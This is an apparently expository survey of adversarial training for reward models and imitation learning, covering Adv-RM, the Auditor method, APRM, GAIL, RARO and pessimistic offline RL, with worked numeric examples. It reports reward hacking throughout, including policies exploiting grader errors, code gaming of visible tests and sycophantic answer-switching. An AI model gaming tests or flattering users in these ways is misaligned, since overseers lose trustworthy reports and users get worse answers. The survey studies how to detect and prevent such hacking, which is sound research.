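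Bukharin and colleagues tested the attack on three leading graders with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. In 100%, 83% and 79% of sampled cases respectively, the attack outscored an ordinary response that human annotators preferred. They then trained smaller graders against the attacker, and after two rounds the attack stopped working. Policies trained on these graders kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary graders. In a synthetic test with a known gold reward, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was preventing the later decline. The procedure took three times as much compute as ordinary training.

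Disagreement predicted a low gold reward only when it was extreme. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.70 among the attacker's responses but −0.05 among ordinary ones, so penalizing every disagreement would mostly have added noise.

### When both graders overrate H

Now suppose r₂ also scores H at 0.9. The attacker's reward for H is then 0.9 − 7.2 = −6.3, which is lower than its reward of −5.6 for S, so it produces S. The filter discards S because the disagreement about it is below average. No pair enters the training data, and H keeps its score of 0.9. The developers would see the attacker find nothing, as it would against a perfect grader, but a policy trained on r₁ would still learn to give H.

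The rule can also make the grader worse. Suppose the starting model gives P 98% of the time and S and H 1% each, and r₂ mistakenly scores S at 0.1 while still overrating H. S is now the attacker's best response and easily passes the filter. H is the only other response with an above-average score, so it becomes the winner of the pair, and the grader learns to rank H above S.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that graders share. If both graders score H at 0.9, H could be worth 0.9, making both right, or 0, making both wrong by 0.9. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is the disagreement between the graders. Telling the cases apart requires outside information, such as an answer key, or an assumption about how the graders err.

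Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests. If J graders have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent graders would. At ρ = 0.5, nine graders are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real graders were worth about 1.5. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Kohli, in which a panel of nine leading models carried about two votes' worth of independent information. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

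The Adv-RM results may include an example of shared errors. When a Llama model with 405 billion parameters replaced the human annotators, it confirmed 99% of the attacks on the 27-billion-parameter grader and 82% of those on the largest grader. It confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the remaining grader, which is also built on a Llama model, although humans had confirmed 83%. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but this is a single comparison.

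Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied shared errors more directly. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned five graders from each. On a summarisation task, they used graders to pick the best of many candidate summaries and compared the picks with the starting model's summaries. Summaries picked by five separately pretrained graders won 90% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for five graders that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single grader.

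Even so, policies found errors that all five separately pretrained graders shared. Training on the graders' average score made summaries about twice as long. On an assistant task, it raised the share of answers formatted as lists to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. In the synthetic test of Adv-RM, the two graders differed only in the order of their training data, so they were closer to the less diverse kind of ensemble. The attack still succeeded on every test prompt, so even very similar graders have many errors they don't share. Retraining removes only those unshared errors.

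### Geometry inside the grader

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for errors inside a single grader. They freeze the original grader and train a small network, the Auditor, on its internal representations, the numbers it computes just before producing a score. The Auditor outputs A, the probability that a response is genuinely good and not an exploit. The attacker, called the Hacker, has the payoff

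r(y) + 0.5 · log A(y) − 0.1 · KL

so it does best with responses that score highly, escape detection and stay close to the starting model. The Auditor's payoff is log A on genuine responses and log(1 − A) on exploits, plus a term for grouping responses of the same kind together. The two conflict over exploits, but the Auditor also has to recognise genuine responses, which the Hacker doesn't care about.

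The genuine examples are responses that people preferred and that also passed a task-specific check. To decide which of the Hacker's responses are exploits, Beigi and colleagues use a recorded pair for the same prompt and calculate

(1 − C) · G

G, the excess reward, is the margin by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the margin by which the preferred one outscores the rejected one. C compares two directions in the grader's internal representation, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. It is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A response is suspicious if it scores very well but differs from the rejected response in an unusual direction.

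Suppose people preferred S to P, and the Hacker produces H. With the flawed scores, G is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. If C is 0.2, the suspicion score is 0.27. But if H lies in the same direction as S, C is 1 and the suspicion score is zero. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures of this kind and failures caused by faults in the preference data.

Once trained, the Auditor stays fixed, and a new policy receives the reward r · A^γ, where γ is 2 or 3. In one test, the average A was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With those values and γ = 2, S's reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.63, and H's would fall from 0.9 to 0.04. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, and code gaming is how often it exploits visible tests instead of solving the problem.

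| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Grader retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Simply retraining the grader on the Hacker's responses produces most of the reduction in sycophancy. The Auditor reduces sycophancy further and preserves almost all of the helpfulness gained from plain training.

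The geometry contributes little to this. Sycophancy rose from 36.4% to 38.1% when the researchers ignored C and used only the excess reward, and to 40.3% when they treated every response from the Hacker as an exploit. One likely reason is that very high scores were usually undeserved in these tasks. Among the high-scoring responses they examined, exploits outnumbered genuine responses by 74 to 32 for sycophancy and by 303 to 2 for code gaming.

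A rule based on excess reward alone would be riskier where the attacker often finds real improvements. Suppose people had compared P with a worse response that the grader scores at 0.2. S would then have an excess reward of 0.3/0.3 = 1, three times H's in the earlier case. The Auditor would learn to suppress S, even though it is the best response. Geometry could prevent this if S lay in the preferred direction, but these experiments had too few such cases to show how reliably it would.

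### Edits that should not raise a score

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use a rule that needs neither a second grader nor an internal representation: damaging a text shouldn't raise its score. They apply it to reward models and to the models that rank search results. During training, an attacker makes a small change to a response y, producing y′, and benefits if the score rises. The grader's payoff is its fit to the preference data minus

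w · max(0, r(y′) − r(y))²

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Shared errors don't weaken this rule, because the penalty applies even if every other grader also prefers the edited text. But it compares a response only with altered copies of itself. If H happens to be P with something added, the rule pushes H's score down towards 0.5 and the policy switches to S. If H is a separately written response, its score can stay at 0.9.

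To test the reward models, the researchers edited a rejected response for up to 512 steps, stopping if it outscored the preferred one. They also measured how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a preferred response raised its score. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Grader's training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided edits | Edits proposed by a language model | Inserted sentences |
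|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Against simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Against inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined training included every kind of attack in the table except edits proposed by a language model. Those edits still succeeded 97% of the time, but they required 83 steps on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method gave perfect robustness to any attack.

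The more robust graders still improved policy training a little. In pairwise comparisons by a language-model judge, policies trained on the combined grader won 46.1% of the time and lost 39.9% against policies trained on the ordinary grader. With a weaker KL penalty, they won 46.3% and lost 42.6%.

### Checks against a reference solution

In mathematics, a correct solution can supply the labels. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a grader to judge individual steps of a solution. The attacker, called the generator, rewrites a correct step from a reference solution so that it is wrong but plausible. A program labels the result by comparing it with the original step. Its checks include whether the algebra is equivalent, the numbers match and the units are consistent. The system, called APRM, has the following payoffs.

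| Rewritten step | Grader's verdict | Generator's payoff | Grader's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Juneja and colleagues describe the game as general-sum, and the last column confirms it. If the step is still correct, the generator loses 1 whatever the verdict, while the grader gains 1 for accepting the step and loses 1 for rejecting it, so the verdict affects only the grader's payoff.

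However, this game is closer to zero-sum than it looks. A wrong step earns the generator at least 0 and a correct one always earns it −1, so a generator that can always produce a wrong step will never produce a correct one. Only the first two rows then matter, and in both the generator's payoff is (1 − the grader's payoff)/2, so the remaining game is zero-sum once rescaled.

Without KL penalties, the grader at any equilibrium of this game rejects every wrong step the generator could produce. If it accepted one, the generator would switch to that step, and the grader would then gain by rejecting it. But the equilibrium guarantees nothing about how the grader treats correct steps, because the generator never produces any. A grader that rejects everything can therefore be part of an equilibrium, as the blank grader was in the simplest zero-sum design.

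The actual training avoids this because half of the steps the grader sees come straight from reference solutions. A grader that rejected everything would earn an average of 0, compared with 1 for perfect accuracy. The formal game leaves out these reference steps, although they give the grader its incentive to accept good work.

### What the APRM theorems establish

Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires only that each player has finitely many actions and that payoffs vary continuously with the players' probabilities. The proof would still hold if the labelling program reversed every label, but the equilibrium grader would then reject the correct steps.

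Their other main theorem concerns convergence. They add KL penalties and a bonus for randomness to both payoffs, and argue that a suitable learning method then approaches a unique equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks geometrically. The argument has a gap, because it infers strong monotonicity, a property of the whole game, from each player's payoff being strongly concave in that player's own strategy, which is not enough to establish it.

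That inference doesn't hold in general. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and receive −x²/2 + 2xy and −y²/2 + 2xy. Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own number, but the game has three equilibria, in which both players choose −1, both choose 0, or both choose 1. The convergence result holds if the penalties are strong enough to outweigh the players' effects on each other's incentives.

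Strong penalties also change the equilibrium. With a KL weight of 1, no randomness bonus and a grader that initially accepts half of all steps, the grader would still accept 12% of the steps it could identify as wrong. In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues say they don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice, since the proof that one exists is about probability distributions, not neural network weights. The learning method still seems useful, because replacing it with an ordinary one lowered the accuracy of a model guided by the grader from 85.2% to 79.2%.

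The experiments are better evidence that the grader works. When it guided four language models on five mathematics benchmarks, the reported average gain over the best alternative trained grader was 3.4 percentage points. Weighting the published benchmark scores equally gives about 2.3 points. In a test closer to ordinary policy training, the researchers used the finished grader to train a 12-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer.

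### Should the policy be its own attacker?

The policy already searches for high scores, so developers could use its responses as the attacks and save the compute needed for another model. But it seems to be a weak attacker. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three times as long as was best for performance and used them to attack the same three graders. Human annotators judged that these attacks succeeded in 20%, 24% and 18% of cases, far below the dedicated attacker's rates. The overtrained policies' responses were often still good, with only minor quirks.

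The difference comes from the payoffs. Suppose a grader scores S at 0.95 and H at 0.9. The policy outputs S, so its responses never reveal the grader's error about H, which matters if developers reuse the grader. Adv-RM's attacker would search for H if r₂ scored it low. Beigi and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave the Hacker the same reward as the policy. The share of verified exploits among the Hacker's attacks fell from 71% to 44%, and the policy trained afterwards hacked more.

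Teaching a model to exploit a grader can also change its behavior in other areas. When Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only on code gaming, its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy directly. Such side effects matter less in a separate attacker, which developers can discard once the grader is finished, than in the policy, which they have to keep.

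A separate attacker may still miss errors that a policy would make. The APRM grader sometimes accepted solutions in which the model being graded had applied a theorem where its conditions didn't hold. The labelling program checked for such mistakes, but Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator struggled to produce them. Making the generator larger improved the results more than making the grader larger, which fits this explanation.

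Adding more attacks from the same source may not help. Bukharin and colleagues found that using more than about 1,000 attack examples made the final policy worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. Samples of the policy's own work would broaden the training data, but the rules described here can't always label them. For example, APRM's program accepts only steps that closely resemble a reference step, so if the policy solved the problem in a different way, its steps would need labels from another source.

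## A zero-sum grader that compares the policy with experts

A zero-sum grader can do without labels if it has good behaviour to compare with. Suppose developers have recorded an expert's responses, and they pay the grader the margin by which the expert outscores the policy:

J_r(expert) − J_r(π)

The policy's payoff is the same margin with the sign reversed. The policy can't affect the expert's score, so in practice training still only pushes it to raise its own. Unlike the plain zero-sum grader, this one doesn't gain by scoring everything 0, because a uniform cut lowers both averages equally. The expert's responses are also recorded in advance, so they can't adapt to the grader, whereas a second trained policy could learn to cooperate with it.

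The grader chooses from a class of allowed rewards, such as all scores between 0 and 1. Let D(π) be the largest margin by which the expert beats the policy π under any reward in the class. The guarantee then takes four steps:

1. No single reward can give a larger margin than D(π). If the gold reward g is in the class, then J_g(expert) − J_g(π) ≤ D(π).
2. A policy that copied the expert exactly would have a margin of zero under every reward. If copying is possible, the lowest achievable D is therefore zero or less.
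3. At equilibrium the policy minimises D, so D(π) ≤ 0 and the policy's gold reward is at least the expert's.
4. If the class also contains the opposite of every reward, any lead over the expert under one reward is a deficit under its opposite. D is then exactly zero, and the policy matches the expert under every reward in the class.

The designers don't have to know which reward in the class is the gold one. Small errors also have limited effects. If training stops at D = 0.05, the policy's gold reward is at most 0.05 below the expert's. If the class contains only an approximation to the gold reward, accurate to within 0.02 on every response, that shortfall can grow by at most 0.04.

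In the three-response example, suppose the expert always gives S and the grader may use any scores from 0 to 1. Against a policy that gives S 70% of the time, P 20% and H 10%, the grader maximizes D by scoring S at 1 and the others at 0, which gives D = 0.3. The gap in gold reward is 0.14. The policy can bring D to zero only by always giving S.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy et al., 2021) extends the argument to tasks with many steps. If the margin per step is at most ε, the policy's total shortfall over T steps is at most proportional to εT. To get this bound, developers have to run the policy and score it in the situations it reaches. If they only check its choices in situations from the expert's recordings, they don't need to run it, but the policy's shortfall can grow with T², because one early mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where the recordings don't show how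 to recover.

### Doing better than the expert

Suppose the expert always gives P. If any scores from 0 to 1 are allowed, D(π) is the probability that the policy gives something else, so the policy minimizes it by always giving P, which has a gold reward of 0.5. Always giving S would make D(π) equal 1, because the class includes a reward that scores P at 1 and S at 0.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, exclude rewards of this kind. They assume that the gold reward is a weighted average of known features, and that the designers know each feature is good, though not how much it matters. The grader chooses the weights, which can't be negative and must add to 1. The value of the game is

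v* = max over policies of [ min over weights of ( J_w(π) − J_w(expert) ) ]

The game's value, v*, can't be negative. By the minimax theorem, v* would be the same if the grader fixed its weights first. The policy could then choose the best behaviour for those weights, which would score at least as well as the expert's.

Their algorithm trains a policy on the current weights, compares its features with the expert's, shifts weight towards the features on which it did relatively badly, and repeats. The final policy picks one of the trained policies at random each time it runs. With enough recordings and enough rounds, they prove that with high probability

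J_g(π) ≥ J_g(expert) + v* − ε

The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. When v* is positive, the policy is better than the expert.

For example, suppose the features are correctness and polish, the expert always gives P, and the gold reward happens to be correctness alone.

| Response | Correctness | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 |
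| H | 0 | 0.9 |

S beats P on both features, so a policy that always gives S scores at least 0.1 above the expert whatever the weights. The equilibrium policy gives S 82% of the time and H 18%, which puts it 0.155 ahead of the expert on each feature. Its gold reward is 0.655, compared with the expert's 0.5. Always giving S would earn a higher gold reward, but the weights are unknown, and including H hedges against the possibility that polish matters more.

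The restriction helps only if the grader can still choose the gold reward. If the designers had left out correctness, the policy would always give H, which beats the expert by 0.4 on polish but has a gold reward of 0. If they had instead allowed the negative of each feature, the policy would have to match the expert on both features, and only P does that. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when it is unclear whether more of the feature is better, although the policy then merely imitates the expert.

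Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One deliberately bad expert drove slowly, hit cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. An earlier algorithm that matches the expert's features reproduced this behaviour. Syed and Schapire's policy drove at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed on the road. Their method produced the same behaviour without an expert, when the grader just minimised the policy's score. Every allowed reward valued some mixture of speed and safety, so that grader couldn't give all behaviour the same low score.

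### Adversarial imitation

Hand-picked features are hard to find for complicated tasks. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced them with a neural network that tries to tell the policy's actions from the expert's. If D(s, a) is the network's estimated probability that action a in situation s came from the policy, the grader's payoff is

average of log D(s, a) over the policy's actions + average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the expert's actions

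The policy is trained to lower this total, so the game is zero-sum apart from an optional bonus that rewards the policy for randomness. Against the best possible grader, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

Ho and Ermon tested this approach on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid robot walk, the approach matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while directly copying the expert's actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Two earlier methods with restricted rewards, one using Syed and Schapire's class of rewards, did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. Ho and Ermon explain that such methods can fail because a restricted class may contain no reward that accounts for the expert's behaviour.

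### Why the grader ends up uninformative

These guarantees cover the policy. They don't cover the grader, and developers who want to keep the grader for later use may be disappointed.

If the expert always gives S and the policy learns to do the same, the margin is zero under every reward, so changing the scores doesn't change the grader's objective. Any scores are then part of an equilibrium as long as neither P nor H outscores S. One such grader gives every response 0.5, and training a new policy on it wouldn't favor S over H. Another scores S, P and H at 1, 0 and 0.9. If a later policy couldn't produce S and began by choosing evenly between P and H, training on that grader would lower its gold reward from 0.25 to 0. The frozen grader therefore fails the reuse test, even though the policy it trained is perfect. Having the grader commit first wouldn't help, as in any zero-sum game.

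In Ho and Ermon's game, the grader is necessarily uninformative when the policy behaves exactly like the expert. Its best estimate is then 1/2 for everything they do, so all of that behaviour gets the same score. The grader can also end up poor when the policy beats its expert. In the correctness and polish example, the equilibrium weights of 27% and 73% give S and H the same score of 0.655. If the scores differed, the policy would give only the higher-scoring response.

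A KL penalty changes this, because the grader then has to hold the policy away from its reference. Suppose the expert gives S 50% of the time, P 49% and H 1%, the reference chooses evenly, and β is 0.1. The policy matches the expert only if

r(y) = β · log( expert(y) / π_ref(y) ) + a constant

This puts S above P by 0.002 and above H by 0.39, whereas the gold rewards differ by 0.3 and 0.8. The scores are informative, but they measure how much more often the expert gives each response than the reference does, rather than the response's quality.

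### Learning to reason from expert answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies the idea to language models that reason before they answer. Many fields have plenty of expert answers but no program to check new ones. The recorded answers usually lack the reasoning behind them, and a model could reach the same answer through too many chains of reasoning to add up their probabilities and get the answer's likelihood. Cai and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty, one can raise the likelihood of the expert answers without computing this sum, by training a reward to score them above the policy's.

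The first version of RARO used a grader, called a critic, that read one answer at a time and earned 1 for correctly labelling it as the expert's or the policy's. The policy earned 1 if the critic labelled its answer as the expert's. As the policy's answers came closer to the expert's, the critic could only guess, which made the policy's rewards noisy. The final version shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. The critic reasons about them, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

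| Critic's verdict | Critic's payoff | Policy's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tie | τ_crit | τ_pol | τ_crit + τ_pol |

The game is constant-sum only if the two tie rewards add to 1. Cai and colleagues used 0.55 for the critic and 0.6 for the policy on their two mathematical tasks, and 0.5 and 0.6 for poetry, so the sums were 1.15 and 1.1. Rescaling the payoffs can't make these games zero-sum. Between the first two rows, one player gains exactly what the other loses, so both players' payoffs would have to be scaled equally, and the tie would still have a different sum. If the answers are indistinguishable, a guess earns each player 0.5 on average, while a tie in the mathematical tasks earns the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6, so both prefer the tie.

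The sum of the tie rewards also affects what the policy should aim for. A critic that is right with probability q earns more by picking an answer than by calling a tie only when q is above τ_crit, and the policy then gets 1 − q on average. If the tie rewards add to at least 1, the policy always does better with a tie than with a critic that can tell the answers apart. If they add to less, it may not. For example, suppose a tie gives the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.2. A policy whose answers the critic identifies 60% of the time earns 0.4, but one that matches the expert perfectly and receives a tie earns only 0.2. This made little difference in practice when Cai and colleagues varied the policy's tie reward on one task. Validation accuracy was 42.0% with a reward of 0.6, 40.2% with 0.4 and 40.8% with 0.2.

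Keeping the game stable required further measures. One language model plays both roles, and each training batch mixes its work as policy and critic. Half of the critic's comparisons use policy answers from earlier in training. Without these, the policy cycled through old tricks that the critic could no longer detect, and the critic eventually labeled every comparison a tie. The critic also did this when it had to judge without reasoning first. On DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, the smallest model reached 41.3% with the full method. It reached 35.4% without the old answers, 35.9% without the critic's reasoning, 36.9% when answers were judged one at a time, and 38.6% without ties. Using separate models for the two roles gave 39.4%, which differs from the full method's score by less than the margin of error.

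The table compares RARO with the best of several methods that also use only expert answers, and with reinforcement learning that uses a program to check answers. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. For poetry, the experts are published poets, and the figures show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the poet's.

| Task and model size (parameters) | Starting model | Best alternative | RARO | With a checking program |
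|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 1.5 billion | 0% | 2.3% | 7.8% | – |
| Poetry, 3 billion | 0% | 6.6% | 17.2% | – |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO did better in every row than the other methods that don't use a checking program. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than when training with the program, and on Countdown RARO also needed more steps.

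None of these runs reached the equilibrium in the theory. A policy that matched the poets would win about half of the comparisons, but the largest model won a quarter. On poetry, the two players' rewards also oscillated during training. In one run, the critic called about 70% of pairs a tie after 150 steps, but it was still useful. When it chose among sixteen answers by knockout tournament, the largest model's DeepMath accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%, though the same procedure left that model's poetry win rate at 25.0%. A tournament is an easier test than training a new policy, since the critic only has to rank answers of a kind it has already seen.

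### Style and substance

A grader rewarded for identifying the expert will use any difference it can find. If the expert writes in short sentences and the policy in long ones, the grader can tell them apart by sentence length, and the policy learns to write short sentences. RARO's critic is given only final answers, which limits the problem, but it is more serious for graders that also read the reasoning.

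Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the labels to discourage this. They label the policy's reasoning good if it reaches the same answer as the expert's and bad otherwise. They also deliberately corrupt some expert reasoning and label it bad. The good and bad examples then both include text in the policy's style and in the expert's, so style alone doesn't separate them.

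The game is then no longer zero-sum. When the policy's answer agrees with the expert's, both players gain from a high score. Otherwise their interests conflict, much as in the prover-verifier games. The grader also still has the corrupted examples to detect after the policy has caught up with the expert, so a constant grader is no longer a best response. However, flawed reasoning that happens to reach the expert's answer still counts as good.

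Fanconi and colleagues compared their method with training models directly to imitate the expert's reasoning. Their method did better in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, using the best of three versions of the reward for each combination. Results depended heavily on the version. On grade-school mathematics, one model scored 85.8% when the grader judged only the end of the reasoning and 38.4% when it judged every token, while imitation scored 70.1%. Using the trained graders to choose among sixteen solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. Most of the graders still helped when transferred to another task or model.

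Expert comparison can also supplement another reward. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody, without hearing the notes in advance. A fixed, learned reward for harmony led the model to repeat a few safe chords. They added a second grader, trained to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in published songs, and rewarded the model with the sum of the harmony reward, some rule-based penalties and the second grader's score. The second grader's payoff depends only on how well it distinguishes the two sources, so the whole game is general-sum.

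Each of the two learned rewards penalizes a failure that the other misses. The second grader isn't given the melody, so on its own it would give high scores to realistic chords for the wrong tune, while dull repetition scores well on the harmony reward but doesn't resemble real songs. On test melodies, adding the second grader raised a measure of chord diversity from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the original songs, and the share of melody notes that fit the chords rose slightly, from 47.6% to 49.7%. Twelve experienced musicians rated the system higher than an earlier one without the second grader on how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had.

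To keep the second grader from getting too far ahead, Wu and colleagues updated it once for every five model updates during a 200-step warm-up, and after that only when the model had recently been fooling it. The grader received 40 updates during the warm-up and only 27 in the remaining 800 steps. Doubling the weight on its score reduced harmony without adding diversity. When they removed the rule-based penalties, the model went back to reward hacking and produced sequences that weren't valid chords, even though the second grader was still comparing them with real songs.

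## A zero-sum grader limited to rewards that fit the data

Syed and Schapire kept the grader away from harmful rewards by choosing its features by hand. Preference data can do the same job. The grader may be as hostile as it likes, provided its scores agree with the judgements people have already made. The policy then solves

max over π of [ min over r in R(D) of ( J_r(π) − J_r(base) ) ]

where D is the data and R(D) is the set of rewards that fit it. Researchers call this approach pessimism, because the policy prepares for the worst reward the data allow. The formula subtracts the baseline policy's score because comparisons between responses reveal only differences in reward.

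Suppose the data compare S with P but never include H, and two candidate rewards fit them. Both score S at 0.8 and P at 0.5, but one scores H at 0 and the other scores it at 0.9. The baseline always gives P.

| Policy's response | Gain if H is worth 0 | Gain if H is worth 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The policy gives S and gains 0.3 whichever candidate is right. But if the two candidates had scored H at 0.85 and 0.9, H's worst-case gain would have been 0.35, and the policy would have chosen H. The gold reward would then have fallen from 0.5 to 0, despite the supposed guarantee.

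### A penalty instead of a limit

A strict limit requires a cutoff for how well a reward must fit. The alternative is to let the grader choose any scores between 0 and 1 and pay it

−( J_r(π) − J_r(base) ) − w · misfit(r)

The first term rewards the grader for giving the policy a low score, and the second rewards it for accuracy on the data. If w is 0, only the first term counts, and the policy can do no better than copy the baseline. If w is very large, the grader scores S and P accurately and can lower the policy's score only through H, where no data contradict it.

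For example, let the misfit be the mean squared error on a labelled sample split evenly between S and P, and let w be 10. Against a policy that always gives S, the grader lowers S to 0.7 and raises the baseline's P to 0.6. Any further distortion would add more to the misfit penalty than the grader gained. S still scores higher, so the policy keeps giving it. At w = 4, the penalty for distortion is smaller. At equilibrium, the grader scores both responses at 0.65 and the policy gives S only 60% of the time, for a gold reward of 0.68.

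Like the KL penalty earlier, the misfit stops the payoffs from cancelling exactly, but the game still has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game because the policy can't affect the misfit.

### Relative pessimism

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar payoff to tasks with many steps. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from recordings of another policy, the behaviour policy, and can't try anything out. The grader is a critic, which estimates how much total reward will follow each action. It minimises

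estimated gain + w · inconsistency

The estimated gain is how much more the critic values the policy's actions than the recorded ones. The inconsistency, known as the Bellman error, is how far the critic's values are from the recorded reward plus the value of what comes next.

Cheng and colleagues set this up as a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads. The value of an action depends on what the policy will do afterwards, so the policy must be set before the critic can evaluate it. Only the critic's objective penalizes inconsistency, which makes the game general-sum. They describe earlier methods, in which the two objectives are exact opposites, as the zero-sum special case. In practice, they approximate the order of play by giving the critic a learning rate 1,000 times the policy's.

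The main theorem is that the resulting policy is never worse than the behaviour policy, for any w of 0 or more. The true values have no inconsistency, so for them the sum equals the true gain. The critic minimises the sum, so its estimated gain can't exceed the true one. As in the comparison with experts, copying guarantees an estimated gain of zero, so the best policy's true gain is at least zero.

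This argument requires the critic's class to contain the true values of every policy and the policy's class to contain the behaviour policy. It also assumes unlimited data. With N recorded steps, the policy can fall short by an amount that shrinks as N grows, plus any error from incomplete training.

The same proof works if the policy receives the whole sum, including the inconsistency, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the game being general-sum. The general-sum version can be more cautious. In the three-response game with w = 4, a policy that moves first gives S 30% of the time in the general-sum version, where it receives only the estimated gain, and 60% of the time in the zero-sum version. At w = 8, it gives S 60% and 100% of the time, respectively.

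The guarantee does depend on comparing the policy with the behaviour policy, which Cheng and colleagues call relative pessimism. Absolute pessimism minimises the policy's score with no baseline. In the zero-sum version of the three-response game with w = 0.1, a grader using absolute pessimism can lower the scores for S and P to 0 with little penalty. The policy can then give H up to 87% of the time without reducing its payoff, and at 87% its gold reward is 0.09. When the baseline is subtracted, the policy stays close to P and gets a gold reward of just over 0.5.

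Experiments on simulated robots support the distinction. On a running task with a mixture of mediocre and expert recordings, the behaviour policy scored 64.3, the relative method 94.8 and the absolute one 39.7. On a hopping task, the relative method beat the behaviour policy for values of w from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute method did so only for a narrow range of values. Cheng and colleagues chose w for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator. They argue that the guarantee makes such testing safer, since developers can start at w = 0 and increase w until performance drops.

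The method failed on recordings of people controlling a robotic hand. In one task the demonstrators scored 86.1 and the trained policy scored 0.1. None of the other offline methods in the comparison beat the demonstrators on these datasets either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depended on things the policy couldn't take into account, so the policy class didn't contain the behaviour policy and the theorem didn't apply.

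### Replacing the adversary with imitation

For language models, the adversary can disappear from training altogether. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from the penalised game, with the Bradley–Terry loss as the misfit and a KL penalty on the policy. They prove that, under certain conditions on the class of rewards, the grader can commit first without changing the solution. As in the comparison with experts, the KL penalty ties each reward to the policy it would produce: r(y) is β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) plus a constant. Substituting this into the grader's problem leaves a single loss for the policy to minimise:

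preference loss + ηβ · average of −log π(y) over the baseline's responses

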